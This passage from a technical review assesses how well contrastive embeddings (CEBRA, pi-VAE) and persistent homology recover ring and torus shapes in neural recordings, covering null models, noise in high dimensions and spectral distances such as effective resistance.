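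Recovering the true latents from time alone requires stronger assumptions. The animal must visit all latent states equally often, which a rat that spends half the session at a water spout does not do. The activity must also determine the latent state uniquely, and the changes from one moment to the next must follow the distribution implied by the similarity measure. For cosine similarity, the changes must be spread evenly around the current state. Under these assumptions, CEBRA recovers the latents up to an affine transformation (a linear transformation plus a shift).

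With behavioural labels, the researcher chooses how to draw the pairs, so the assumption about changes is easy to meet. The guarantee is also less informative, because CEBRA recovers the label itself, up to an affine transformation. In the proof, the embedding leaves out everything else that affects the neurons.

In both cases, the theory treats activity as an exact function of its causes, a poor description of 25-millisecond bins where most cells fire no spikes. pi-VAE's theorem allows for noise but assumes that it is Poisson.

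### Results on simulated and real recordings

Schneider and colleagues first tested CEBRA on Zhou and Wei's simulation, in which two latent variables drive 100 neurons. Over 100 runs, a linear map from CEBRA's embedding recovered the true latents significantly better than one from pi-VAE, LFADS, t-SNE or UMAP. CEBRA also beat pi-VAE when the researchers replaced the Poisson noise with other kinds. This measure favours methods designed to recover the latents up to a linear map, which t-SNE and UMAP are not.

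In the rat recordings, CEBRA trained with position and direction labels decoded position with a median error of about 5 centimetres. The error for pi-VAE was 12 centimetres, but the comparison is uneven because CEBRA used 250 milliseconds of activity and pi-VAE only 25. Schneider and colleagues built conv-pi-VAE to use the same 250 milliseconds, in ten bins, as CEBRA. Its error for the rat that Zhou and Wei had analysed was still 11 centimetres. Across all four rats, however, the CEBRA supplement reports no significant difference between CEBRA and conv-pi-VAE with its original decoding procedure (p = 0.9).

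They also compared embeddings between rats. They averaged each rat's embedding within 100 position bins for each running direction, then measured how well a linear map could turn one rat's averages into another's.

| Method | Average R² between rats |
|---|---|
| CEBRA, position and direction labels | 94.3% |
| CEBRA, time only | 77.1% |
| conv-pi-VAE, labels used for inference | 74.7% |
| t-SNE | 67.9% |
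| LFADS, automatically tuned | 64.2% |
| conv-pi-VAE, labels left out of inference | 53.1% |
| UMAP | 41.1% |

The result in the first row is impressive, but it partly follows from the experimental setup. All four rats ran on the same kind of track and their data had the same labels, so any method that recovers the labels will give similar embeddings. Time-only CEBRA is the fairer test, and its lead over t-SNE and LFADS was not statistically significant.

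Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on vision using neural recordings from mice that watched a 30-second film ten times. As labels, they used the 768 numbers that DINO, a pretrained image network, produced for each of the film's 900 frames. They pooled neurons from several mice, held out the tenth showing for testing, and used CEBRA to predict which frame was on the screen from the neural activity. The predictions were correct to within one second more than 95% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

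This shows that visual cortex carries detailed information about the film, but CEBRA wasn't essential for extracting it. CEBRA's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of naive Bayes, a simple classifier applied directly to the population vectors, when both used 330 milliseconds of activity from 50 or more neurons. CEBRA's average error in frames was smaller, and the version trained jointly on electrode and calcium recordings was clearly more accurate when decoding used only one frame of activity from 400 or more neurons.

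### Does the label draw the ring?

Schneider and colleagues ran persistent cohomology on 1,000 random points from the rat embedding. They found one piece, one loop and no void, whether the encoder had 3, 8 or 16 outputs. The circular coordinate from the loop followed the rat's position and direction. A loop makes sense because many place cells fire differently in the two running directions, so rightward and leftward runs form separate arcs that meet at the ends of the track.

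A bar counted only if it was longer than the longest bar from 500 more embeddings trained with shuffled labels. These shuffled embeddings spread over the whole sphere and had a void instead of a loop. This control rules out the possibility that the encoder makes a ring from any labels it receives. But the shuffled runs used the same population vectors as the real one, so the comparison tests whether the labels are related to the activity, not whether the cloud of population vectors has a hole.

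A label-guided embedding can miss part of what a population encodes. Suppose the population encodes two independent angles, heading and something unknown, so that its activity lies on a torus. Training on heading should give a ring, because the paired samples have only heading in common. An analyst with only the embedding would report a ring attractor and miss the second angle. Two variables that rise and fall together in the task can also each give a well-organised embedding, even when only one of them drives the neurons.

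Held-out decoding separately tests whether a flexible encoder has memorised the labels. In one comparison, the median error on test data was 5.8 centimetres with real labels and 44.7 centimetres with shuffled labels, close to the 47 centimetres expected from random guesses on a track of this length. The activity therefore does contain position information. This test does not cover the barcode, because Schneider and colleagues computed it from an embedding trained on the full dataset. They also trained the time-only embeddings on all the data and held out test periods only for the decoder, though those embeddings had no position labels to memorise.

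Training on time alone also produced a ring, which is the best evidence against the objection that labels impose the shape. The encoder could produce the same loop on every lap only if the activity repeated. Time is still a kind of label, however, and any slow change, including electrode drift, helps the encoder distinguish moments 250 milliseconds apart from moments half an hour apart. A barcode computed from the population vectors, as in the head-direction studies, would be more direct evidence.

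With pi-VAE, the label can enter the picture even after training, because the usual estimate of the latents combines the activity with the label:

q(z | y, u) ∝ q(z | y) p(z | u)

If the estimate of a latent from activity is 0 with variance 1, and the estimate from the label is 3 with variance 0.25, the combined estimate is 2.4, with four-fifths of the weight on the label. Zhou and Wei checked for this influence by inferring the latents from activity alone, and found similar but more diffuse structure. The effect can be large: in the comparison between rats, leaving out the labels lowered conv-pi-VAE's score from 74.7% to 53.1%. CEBRA does not need labels after training.

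### The sphere, the temperature and the time offset

CEBRA with three normalised outputs places every point on the surface of an ordinary sphere. A torus can't fit on that surface without overlapping itself, so the embedding can't display the grid-cell torus correctly, however good the data. Four outputs are enough in principle. The sphere also encloses a void, which appears in the barcode when points cover the sphere evenly, so a void in a three-output embedding may come from the sphere rather than from neural activity. CEBRA has an option that replaces cosine similarity with squared distance and no longer confines the outputs to a sphere.

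The embedding also depends on the temperature, τ. In the numerical example, the closest negative supplies 45% of the total push away from the reference at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore spreads out close neighbours, while a high one shapes the embedding more evenly. Schneider and colleagues varied τ from 0.1 to 3.21 and found that it affected the embedding's appearance more than its consistency. They used τ = 1 for the labelled rat embeddings and 2.25 for the time-only ones. They ran the cohomology on labelled embeddings at τ = 1, so it would be useful to know whether the loop survives at other values.

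The time offset determines which differences the encoder can ignore. A rat running at 50 centimetres per second covers 12.5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, so training with that offset pulls together positions about that far apart. With a very short offset, the encoder can match two inputs by the spikes they share, including noise. If it reads ten bins and the positive is one bin later, for example, the inputs share nine bins. The rat settings avoid this because an offset of ten bins leaves no overlap. In recordings from a monkey's somatosensory cortex, however, the offset was 10 milliseconds and the smoothing kernel was 40 milliseconds wide, so time-only pairs shared much of their noise.

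### Which neurons carry a latent

Measuring how much an encoder's output changes with each neuron's activity can give the wrong answer about which neurons carry a latent variable. Suppose neuron 1 fires in proportion to latent a, and neuron 2 in proportion to a + b. To recover b, the encoder has to subtract neuron 1's activity from neuron 2's. The output for b therefore depends on both neurons, even though neuron 1 carries no information about b on its own.

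The correct map is the Jacobian of the process that generates the activity, a table of how much each neuron changes with each latent. In this example, inverting the encoder's table gives it exactly:

encoder: [1, 0; −1, 1]

inverse: [1, 0; 1, 1]

The rows of the inverse are neurons and the columns are latents, and the zero means that neuron 1 doesn't respond to b. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with xCEBRA, a method that combines an attribution step, the "Inverted Neuron Gradient", with a regularised form of contrastive training. Regularisation matters because when there are more neurons than latents, many encoders recover the same latents from different combinations of neurons, and their gradients differ.

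An earlier workshop version, *Identifiable attribution maps using regularized contrastive learning*, reports a close match to the true map on synthetic data and a proof that the hybrid training can't overfit to random training distributions. Such a guarantee would help protect against label leakage, but it wouldn't help with a label that is merely correlated with the true variable, because such a label isn't random.

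### When the latent state moves in a consistent direction

Time-only CEBRA compares two moments using the same encoder and a symmetric similarity measure, so it cannot represent a state's tendency to move in one direction. This is a reasonable approximation for heading if an animal turns left and right about equally often. It is a worse approximation for a rat shuttling along a track, because the rat's hippocampal states go around their loop in the same direction on every lap.

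González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, prove that contrastive learning without a model of the dynamics can't identify latent dynamics. Schneider also led the work on CEBRA, so this is partly a criticism from within. Their alternative, dynamics contrastive learning, moves the reference forward in time before comparing it with the positive:

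ψ(x, y) = −‖F(h(x)) − h(y)‖²

Here h is the encoder and F is a learned rule for one time step. If the true rule is one-to-one, the random disturbances are Gaussian, and the activity determines the latent state, the method recovers the latents up to an affine transformation. It also recovers the rule in the transformed coordinates.

They tested this on simulations with a million time points each. The table gives the percentage of variance in the true latents explained by a linear map from the embedding. The Lorenz system is a standard set of three equations with chaotic behaviour.

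| How the latents move | No dynamics model | With a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps only | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Steady rotation | 73.6 | 99.0 |
| Switching between rotations | 76.8 | 99.5 |
| Lorenz system, little noise | 41.0 | 94.1 |
| Lorenz system, much noise | 99.7 | 94.1 |

The last row helps explain why CEBRA often works anyway. When random disturbances are larger than the systematic movement, ignoring the movement does little harm. In that case, adding a dynamics model lowered the score. In the Lorenz simulations, the dynamics model improved the latents, although it didn't predict the next state meaningfully better than assuming no change.

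González Laiz and colleagues compared several other methods on the switching rotations. With little noise, permutation contrastive learning, an older contrastive method, recovered 91% of the variance, compared with 84% for TDRL, a recent VAE-based method, and 77% for time-only CEBRA. With more noise, CEBRA recovered 99% and the other two about 80%. The ranking depends on which method's assumptions the simulation satisfies, and González Laiz and colleagues say a fully fair comparison isn't possible.

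Their only test on neural data used calcium recordings of mice watching the same 30-second film. Adding linear dynamics made repeated training runs agree more closely at every time offset except the shortest, one frame, where it made no difference. The gain was greatest at 30 frames, or one second. The embedding also followed roughly the same circular path on each showing, and this structure disappeared when they shuffled the time points. These results are encouraging but don't show that the model found the true latents, with or without the dynamics.

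## Choosing a null model for a claimed shape

The stability theorem guarantees that small errors can't remove a long bar, but an accidental loop can be stable too. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) states, "Stability is not significance". To show that a bar is surprisingly long, a researcher has to compare it with bars from data without the claimed shape.

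The usual way is to build surrogate datasets, run each one through the whole analysis from smoothing to barcode, and record its longest bar. If r of the S surrogates have a bar at least as long as the real one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(S + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real recording as one more draw from the null model, so with S surrogates p can't be smaller than 1/(S + 1), even if no surrogate comes close to the real result. The minimum is about 0.02 for 50 shuffles and 0.001 for the 1,000 that Gardner and colleagues used on grid cells. A small p-value is evidence only against the null model that produced the surrogates, so the choice of null model matters more than the number of shuffles.

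### Sliding each neuron in time

The circular-shift shuffle, which Gardner and colleagues used, breaks the coordination between neurons by shifting each neuron's activity in time. Activity that runs off the end of the recording moves to the start, so each neuron keeps its distribution of firing rates and its autocorrelation, which is how strongly its activity at one moment predicts its activity a little later. If the claimed shape is significantly stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data, we can reject the hypothesis that the neurons fire independently.

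A correlated population without any hole can also produce longer bars than its shuffled version. Suppose six shared Gaussian signals each account for a tenth of the total variance of 100 z-scored neurons. The first six principal components then have variances of about 10, compared with about 1 after shuffling. The real cloud is about three times as wide in those six directions, so with Euclidean distances the bars that arise by chance are about three times as long. Using cosine distance removes most of this size effect, as does comparing ratios of death to birth instead of lifetimes. But correlated clouds can differ from uncorrelated ones in other ways, such as by having dense clusters.

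The shuffle can also be too strict. If an animal turns at a constant speed, shifting a head-direction cell's spikes in time only changes its apparent preferred direction. The shuffled population still forms a ring, so the test can't distinguish the real ring from the shuffled one. Very regular laps on a track would cause a milder version of the same problem.

The *CANNs* toolkit uses the circular-shift shuffle for clouds of time points. Its developers screened 66 grid-cell modules and found two, one or no stable loops, depending on the module. They picked 20 modules that already looked promising and ran 100 shuffles on each. Their threshold for a strong torus is the 99.9th percentile of the shuffled lifetimes. But 100 shuffles give only 100 longest bars, so that percentile is practically the longest of them, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. More shuffles would allow a stricter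 test but wouldn't correct for the selection, and the developers warn that the 20 modules don't show how common tori are.

### Loops from smooth signals

Keeping the autocorrelation in the null model matters because smooth signals can produce loops on their own. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn applied PCA to signals that were either smooth or time-shifted copies of one another. The components oscillated even though the signals didn't. Dyer and Kording discuss this demonstration in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

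The reason is a short calculation. Suppose the covariance c between two time bins depends only on the time between them, and treat the recording as circular to keep the algebra simple. The time courses of the principal components are the eigenvectors of this covariance, and a cosine is one of them:

Σ_s c(t − s) cos(ωs) = [Σ_u c(u) cos(ωu)] × cos(ωt)

The term in square brackets is the eigenvalue, and it equals the Fourier transform of c. The sine of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. Park (2024) derives a similar link for physical systems on a regular grid in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*. In smooth signals the slowest frequencies have the most variance, so the first two components are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle over the recording. Plotted against each other, they trace a circle, as for the 12-point ring. If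 the recording isn't circular, the plot is an arc, as for the 12-point chain.

Slow electrode drift could produce a ring that the activity goes around once, if the drift affects each neuron differently. Scrambling each neuron's time bins, as in parallel analysis, would make this ring look significant because scrambling removes the smoothness of the activity. The circular-shift shuffle keeps the smoothness and joins the end of the recording to the start, so its surrogates tend to contain the same false ring. Checking whether the activity returns to the same states on separate occasions also helps guard against this error.

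Dyer and Kording also mention jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotating activity, which can find rotations that don't exist. They say more flexible models might help, but warn that these can overfit.

### Surrogates that keep more of the data

Some analyses first average the activity at each location, so each point in the cloud represents a place in the room rather than a moment in time. For these clouds, the CANNs toolkit shuffles the values in each neuron's rate map among the places the animal visited. The shuffle preserves each neuron's distribution of rates but destroys the smoothness of its map and its coordination with other neurons. Any population with smooth maps might therefore score higher than this null.

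Shifting each map by a random distance would be useless for testing a grid-cell torus, even though it would keep the maps smooth. Grid cells in one module already differ only by such shifts, so the surrogate would be another grid module with its own torus, apart from a seam where each map wraps around. Rotating each map by a random angle would work better because it breaks the shared orientation.

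A stricter null keeps the correlations between neurons. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed testing population-level findings against surrogates that preserve correlations across neurons, times and experimental conditions, and so also account for smoothness and simple tuning. The most basic version draws random Gaussian population vectors with the same mean and covariance as the data. For example, a ring of radius 1 in a plane has a variance of 0.5 along each axis. Its Gaussian surrogate has the same variances, but its points are densest in the middle, where the ring has a hole. If the bar from the real data is much longer than the surrogates' bars, covariance alone doesn't explain it. Dyer and Kording illustrate how little covariance determines the shape of data, using three datasets with identical principal components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing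 of a dinosaur.

Gaussian surrogates can contain negative firing rates, whereas real spike counts are never negative and are often zero. A sparse population might therefore differ from its surrogates without having a hole. Simulating spikes from a fitted model avoids this problem. To test for a ring against an open line, for example, a researcher could fit tuning curves along a line, simulate Poisson spikes from the same number of cells, and compare the real barcode with those from many simulations. This can rule out a specific alternative, although a poor fit could make the real data look unusual for reasons unrelated to a ring.

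The right simulation to use as a null depends on the claim. Di Sarra and colleagues simulated unconnected grid cells whose activity forms a torus. These cells are a good null for the claim that a torus in the open field requires connections between the cells, but not for the claim that a torus is present.

### Statistical theory for barcodes

The largest-gap rule needs no surrogates. The researcher sorts the bars by length and keeps those above the largest gap. For lifetimes of 10, 9, 2 and 1, the rule finds two loops, as for a torus. But it also finds one loop for lifetimes of 3, 1.9 and 1.8, and even pure noise always has a largest gap. The rule gives no error rate unless the researcher also measures the gap in null data. *Modeling of Persistent Homology* (2017) similarly compares the ranked distances of points from the diagonal of the persistence diagram with those in simulated diagrams.

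*Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (Fasy, Lecci and colleagues, 2013) calculates how far sampling error could have moved the ends of the bars. It measures scale by the radius of the balls around the points, half the distance used for Rips complexes. One of its methods takes many random subsamples and records, for each, the largest distance from any point in the full cloud to its nearest point in the subsample. The error bound c is twice the value that only 5% of subsamples exceed. A bar is significant if its lifetime is more than 2c, because sampling error could shift both ends of a shorter bar by c and eliminate it.

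This test is demanding. For a noiseless ring of radius 1, the loop bar has a lifetime of at most 1, so to pass, 95% of the subsamples must come within 0.25 of every data point. Random subsamples need about 100 points each to do that, and the theory requires the full dataset to be much larger than each subsample. A torus needs far more points because it extends in two directions. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that bounds derived from the stability theorem are often conservative, and describes the bottleneck bootstrap as an alternative that doesn't rely on them.

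The subsampling method detected the loop in 500 points spread evenly around a circle, and also in 1,000 points that covered part of the circle only sparsely. A few outliers made the loop non-significant. The theory assumes independent points that lie exactly on a closed manifold, but neural data are noisy and successive time bins are correlated.

Fasy and colleagues also developed a method that looks for holes in a smoothed estimate of the points' density. It handled outliers well but missed the loop on the unevenly sampled circle. It also becomes less precise in higher dimensions, because its error shrinks as √(nh^D) grows, where n is the number of points, D the number of dimensions and h the smoothing width. With their width of 0.3, nh^D is 45 for 500 points in two dimensions, but only about 11 for 15,000 points in six.

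A confidence band can't be used to identify what caused a loop. If electrode drift carried the activity around a ring once, the points would surround a real hole, which could correctly test as significant.

### A universal null distribution

Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, propose that noise bars follow the same distribution in almost any point cloud, after a suitable rescaling. They measure each bar by its ratio of death to birth, which doesn't depend on the size of the cloud. For Rips complexes, their formula simplifies to

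p = exp(−0.56 × ln(death/birth) / G)

where G is the geometric mean of ln(death/birth) over all bars of the same dimension. With 1,000 loop bars, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00005. If G is 0.05, a bar needs a ratio of about 2.4 to pass. If G is 0.1, it needs about 5.9. The ring that the SPUD team found in head-direction cells had a ratio of about 2.7, so it would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

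The ratio helps with false loops that form late. Bobrowski and Skraba sampled 1,000 points from a ring-shaped band with a strip cut out, so the shape had no hole. The barcode still usually had one long bar. The test always rejected this bar when the cut was wide enough, but often accepted it when the cut was too narrow to show in the sample.

The evidence for a universal law is extensive but experimental. It includes results from random walks, a chaotic system, image patches and speech, so dependence between successive points isn't necessarily a problem. Bobrowski and Skraba (2023) present the law as a conjecture in *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis*, and *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) still describes evidence for it rather than a proof. The fit is also hardest to check for the extreme ratios that determine significance.

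Applying the law to neural recordings is risky for two further reasons. First, it fails when points are evenly spaced, and thinning a cloud by repeatedly adding the point furthest from those already chosen makes the spacing more even. Second, the 2022 experiments used 10,000 to a million points, while the standard grid-cell analysis keeps 1,200. With few bars, the real loops can noticeably raise G, which makes them look less significant. A researcher could check the formula on surrogates thinned the same way.

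Comparing two groups of recordings, such as waking and sleep, requires a different test. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) describes one that randomly reassigns the persistence diagrams to the two groups and measures how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. Brown and Farivar also resample the stimuli when they use this test to compare a brain area with a model. Different shapes can have similar diagrams, so a high p-value doesn't show that the shapes match.

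### Loops in brain organoids

A recent claim about brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, shows how much a result can depend on the null model. In *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity*, Bodnia, Basart and colleagues (2026) analysed 18 recordings of human and mouse organoids, with 25 to 197 units each. Each point in their analysis represents a unit rather than a moment in time. They joined units in order of correlation, as Giusti and colleagues did for hippocampal cells, and added up the loops across all thresholds.

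Organoids fire in bursts that involve much of the population. A circular-shift shuffle would break up these bursts, so it would be too weak a null model. Bodnia and colleagues instead looked for pairs of units and pairs of one-millisecond bins where unit A fired only in the first bin and unit B only in the second. They then moved A's spike to the second bin and B's to the first. Repeating this many times scrambles which units fire together, but preserves each unit's total spike count and the number of active units in every bin.

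The real data had significantly more loops than 100 surrogates in 14 of the 18 recordings, after correction for multiple tests. But this null model produces almost no loops. In all but one of the recordings that lasted ten minutes or more, at most 5 of the 100 surrogates had any. The correlation between two units in a surrogate is close to a product of two numbers, one for each unit, and a table of such products can't produce a loop. As Bodnia and colleagues acknowledge, any loops in the real data are then enough for significance.

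The result is good evidence that particular units fire together more than their rates and the population bursts would predict, but weak evidence for an organised shape, because a random ranking of correlations also produces many loops. Different groups of units joining different bursts might be enough to produce the result. A more informative null would keep each unit's general tendency to fire with the others and shuffle the remaining differences among pairs.

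The swaps also destroy each unit's firing pattern over time, so slow changes in individual units could partly explain why the real data beat the null. These changes probably aren't the main cause, because the correlation tables from the two halves of each recording agreed closely (median r = 0.97).

Other controls address technical errors. The researchers removed 361 of the 2,419 units as likely duplicates created by spike sorting. A different rule for finding duplicates gave significant loops in the same 14 recordings and one more. Allowing delays of up to 10 or 20 milliseconds between units preserved the result in 13 of the 14.

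Another control tested whether the loops simply reflected the positions of the electrodes. In four of the five recordings with known positions, the units that formed loops were about as spread out as random units. But two of those four recordings had no significant loops, so the control supports the main claim in only two human recordings and none of the mouse ones.

Nine recordings also had more voids than the surrogates, but these voids were few and short-lived. The Rips construction can create a void from a plain ring, so these voids need further checks before anyone interprets them.

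### Matching the null to the claim

| Claim | Suitable null | Remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between neurons produces the hole | Circular-shift shuffle | A correlated cloud without the claimed shape |
| Neurons' spatial maps are coordinated | Rate maps with their values shuffled among visited places | Smooth maps with no other relation to one another |
| The hole needs more than pairwise correlations | Gaussian surrogates with the same covariance and smoothness | Sparse or non-negative firing |
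| The activity forms a ring, not an open line | Spikes simulated from a fitted line model | A third shape, or a badly fitted model |
| Sampling error didn't create the hole | Confidence band | A real loop caused by drift or another irrelevant signal |
| One bar stands out from the noise bars | Universal null distribution | An irrelevant loop, or a cloud that breaks the conjecture |
| Particular units fire together beyond their rates and shared bursts | Swaps that preserve unit and time-bin totals | Groups that join different bursts, or changes in each unit's own timing |

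## Noise, sampling and how many neurons are enough

A null model protects against reporting a hole that isn't there, but not against missing a real one. Noise, too few cells or too short a recording can leave the barcode without a long bar, even when the population reliably encodes an angle.

### A ring in 50 dimensions

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, show how little noise it takes to hide a loop. They put 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 along every axis. In a flat plot, that much noise would only thicken the ring. But each axis adds its own share to the distance between two points. If the points are δ apart on the clean circle and there are d axes, their expected squared distance is

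δ² + 2σ²d

Here the noise adds 2 × 0.0625 × 50 = 6.25 to the squared distance between two points, while the circle contributes at most 2² = 4. Typical distances therefore range only from √6.25 = 2.5, for points side by side on the circle, to √10.25 = 3.2, for points on opposite sides.

On a clean, dense circle, the loop appears almost immediately and fills in at about r = √3. If the noise added exactly 6.25 to every squared distance, the bar would run from 2.5 to √9.25 = 3.04, a death-to-birth ratio of 1.22, which is well below the √2 needed to rule out a Rips artefact. The noise also varies from pair to pair, giving the squared distance a standard deviation of about 1.25 for neighbouring points and 1.9 for opposite ones. Some distant pairs therefore join before some true neighbours do, and the real loop can no longer be distinguished from accidental ones.

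Removing outliers wouldn't help, because the middle of the ring is empty. Every noisy point is about √(1 + 50 × 0.0625) = 2.03 from the centre. In two dimensions, by contrast, the same noise pushes a few points into the middle, so the loop fills in early.

With Euclidean distance, Damrich and colleagues could no longer detect the loop at a noise level (σ) of about 0.2 in 50 dimensions, or at 0.25 in about 30 dimensions. In both cases, noise adds 2σ²d to the squared distance between points, where d is the number of dimensions, and this is close to 4, the squared diameter of the circle. This suggests that Euclidean distance is likely to fail roughly when noise adds as much to squared distances as the manifold's own squared diameter.

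For spike counts, the square-root transform gives each cell a noise variance of about 1/4, so noise in 100 cells adds about 50 to every squared distance. Suppose each cell's average count varies between 4 and 9 spikes per bin as an animal turns. The square roots then vary between 2 and 3. If they follow a cosine, the squared distance between opposite headings is also about 50, which puts this population at the limit. If the counts fell to zero instead of 4, that squared distance would be about 450, so cells that go silent away from their preferred heading are far more useful than cells that only fire less.

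### The limit of many dimensions

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, prove what happens when the number of noisy dimensions grows while the numbers of points and informative dimensions stay fixed. All the distances between points approach σ√(2d), so the points move towards the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. These corners all join at the same scale, so they form no loop. In the noisy cloud, loops appear at ever larger scales while their lifetimes stay bounded, so the ratio of death to birth approaches 1. With the Čech complex, the error in the barcode grows without limit.

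The stability theorem still holds in this setting, but the noise changes the distances so much that the theorem no longer guarantees anything useful. The proof assumes more dimensions than points, as in some gene-activity data. Neural recordings usually have thousands of time bins and at most a few hundred cells, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a typical recording.

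As a remedy, Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised PCA, which projects the cloud onto its first few principal components, as many as there are informative dimensions, and rescales each to the same variance. They prove that the bars then stay within a bounded distance of the true ones. But they also show that in their limit the components come almost entirely from the noise, so the projection loses the original geometry. The bars fall in roughly the right range of scales but don't necessarily correspond to the real holes.

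Damrich and colleagues object that the true dimension is rarely known. In their tests, keeping too many components left noise in the data and keeping too few damaged the shape, while the rescaling gave no consistent benefit. The objection is weaker for grid cells, where the hexagonal pattern predicts six linear dimensions independently of the barcode, but it applies fully to exploratory recordings from areas with no such theory.

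### Effective resistance

Nearest neighbours can still be informative when the distances are nearly equal. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which points are closest, so the neighbour graph stays the same. Damrich and colleagues therefore build the graph first and compute persistent homology from distances along it.

Effective resistance treats each link in the graph as a 1-ohm resistor and takes the electrical resistance between two points as their distance. In the ring of 12 points, current between opposite points can take two routes of six resistors each, which gives a resistance of 3. Between neighbours the resistance is 11/12. The same quantity describes a random walker:

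resistance(i, j) = (H_ij + H_ji) / V

H_ij is the average number of steps the walker takes to get from i to j, and V is the sum of all the points' link counts.

In large graphs this value approaches 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i is the number of links at point i, and so says nothing about where the points are. Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version, which von Luxburg and colleagues introduced:

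corrected resistance = resistance − 1/d_i − 1/d_j + 2a_ij/(d_i d_j)

Here a_ij is 1 if the two points share a link and 0 otherwise. On the 12-point ring, the correction lowers the resistance between opposite points to 2 and between neighbours to 0.42, which increases the contrast between far and near. Damrich and colleagues prove that the corrected resistance is proportional to the sum of the squared diffusion distances over all walk lengths except the very shortest. An analyst therefore has to choose k but not the number of steps.

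Like diffusion distance, effective resistance changes little when a false link is added to the graph. If the true routes between two points have a combined resistance of 0.2 ohms, adding a false link of 1 ohm lowers it to 1/(5 + 1) = 0.17 ohms. Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to the graph of a noisy circle with 1,000 points and found that shortest paths changed greatly while effective resistance barely changed.

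### The benchmark

They compared Euclidean distance with twelve alternatives on five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a pinched loop shaped like a pair of glasses, a sphere and a torus. Each had 1,000 points in up to 50 dimensions. If a shape has m holes of a given kind, the score is (p_m − p_{m+1})/p_m, where p_m is the m-th longest lifetime. A torus has two loops, so loop lifetimes of 10, 9, 2 and 1 would score (9 − 2)/9 = 0.78. The score is zero if no bar's death is at least 1.25 times its birth.

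| Distance | Noisy circle in 50 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | Score reaches zero at a noise level of about 0.2 |
| Fermat distance, which penalises long jumps | No improvement |
| Distance-to-measure, which pushes isolated points away | Fails at about 0.15 |
| Shortest paths, core distance, t-SNE or UMAP link weights | Modest improvement |
| Distances in a flat t-SNE or UMAP map | Very good, but a flat map can't contain a void |
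| Effective resistance, diffusion distance, Laplacian eigenmaps | Nearly perfect up to about 0.3 |

The torus with 1,000 points was an exception, as effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly. With more points, both outperformed Euclidean distance again. All the methods correctly found no persistent loop on the sphere.

Gardner and colleagues used the same kind of distance for grid cells as the UMAP link weights in the table. Their result is safer than the table suggests because they first reduced the activity to six principal components, which removes most of the noise. The comparison also uses the best settings for each distance on each dataset. Nobody can choose settings that way when the shape is unknown, though the spectral methods weren't very sensitive to their settings. Distance-to-measure was designed to handle outliers rather than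 equal noise on every axis.

The spectral distances also scored higher than their competitors on real data, in six sets of gene-activity measurements with known cycles, mostly from cell division. The malaria parasite has two cycles, one in blood cells and one between human and mosquito. Ordinary correlation distance missed them, while effective resistance and diffusion distance both scored above 0.9. For some methods and datasets the longest bar came from an implausible loop, so it helps to check which points the loop passes through before trusting a long bar.

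Spectral distances recovered the circle in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance did, but they also fail eventually. Random variation in the distances doesn't shrink as dimensions are added, while the circle's contribution does. At a noise level of 0.25, the variation stays near 0.25, but the circle changes a distance by at most 0.7 in 50 dimensions and 0.08 in 5,000. Many of a point's nearest neighbours are then accidental, and a graph built from them can't show the circle. Damrich and colleagues have not proved how much noise their approach tolerates.

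### When more neurons help

All this might suggest that recording more neurons makes matters worse. It does if the extra neurons carry only noise, as Hiraoka and colleagues assume. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How High is 'High'?*, analyse the case where every unit carries some signal. They treat the units' tuning curves as random functions of the latent variable and measure their variety by

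total variance across units / largest eigenvalue of the covariance between units

This quantity equals the number of units if the tuning curves are independent and equally variable, and is smaller if many units duplicate one another. For n time points, the pairwise distances approach those of the true manifold, plus a constant from the noise, once this quantity is much larger than log n. For 15,000 time points, the natural logarithm is only 9.6, so an experiment doesn't need more units than time points. In a simulation with 1,000 points, a ring was unrecognisable with 3 units and clear with 20. The theorem leaves out the constants, so an experimenter can't use it to calculate exactly how many cells to record.

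If the 50-dimensional example is quadrupled to 200 units that all carry the signal, the noise adds 25 to each squared distance and the circle adds up to 16. The random variation for neighbouring points only doubles, from 1.25 to 2.5, so it halves relative to the circle's contribution. But the loop's bar would run from 5 to about 6.1, so its ratio of death to birth is still 1.22. Extra neurons make the real bar stand out from accidental ones without increasing this ratio. A test that uses a fixed threshold for the ratio could therefore reject a loop that is obvious in the barcode.

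Sansford and colleagues also reanalysed about 150 of Gardner and colleagues' grid cells. They compared path lengths through the point cloud with path lengths on the floor of the box. These lengths were closest to proportional when paths on the floor could wrap around the edges of a single grid tile. They interpret this as evidence that the torus preserves real distances as well as topology, although the relationship becomes nonlinear for the longest paths.

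### How many grid cells

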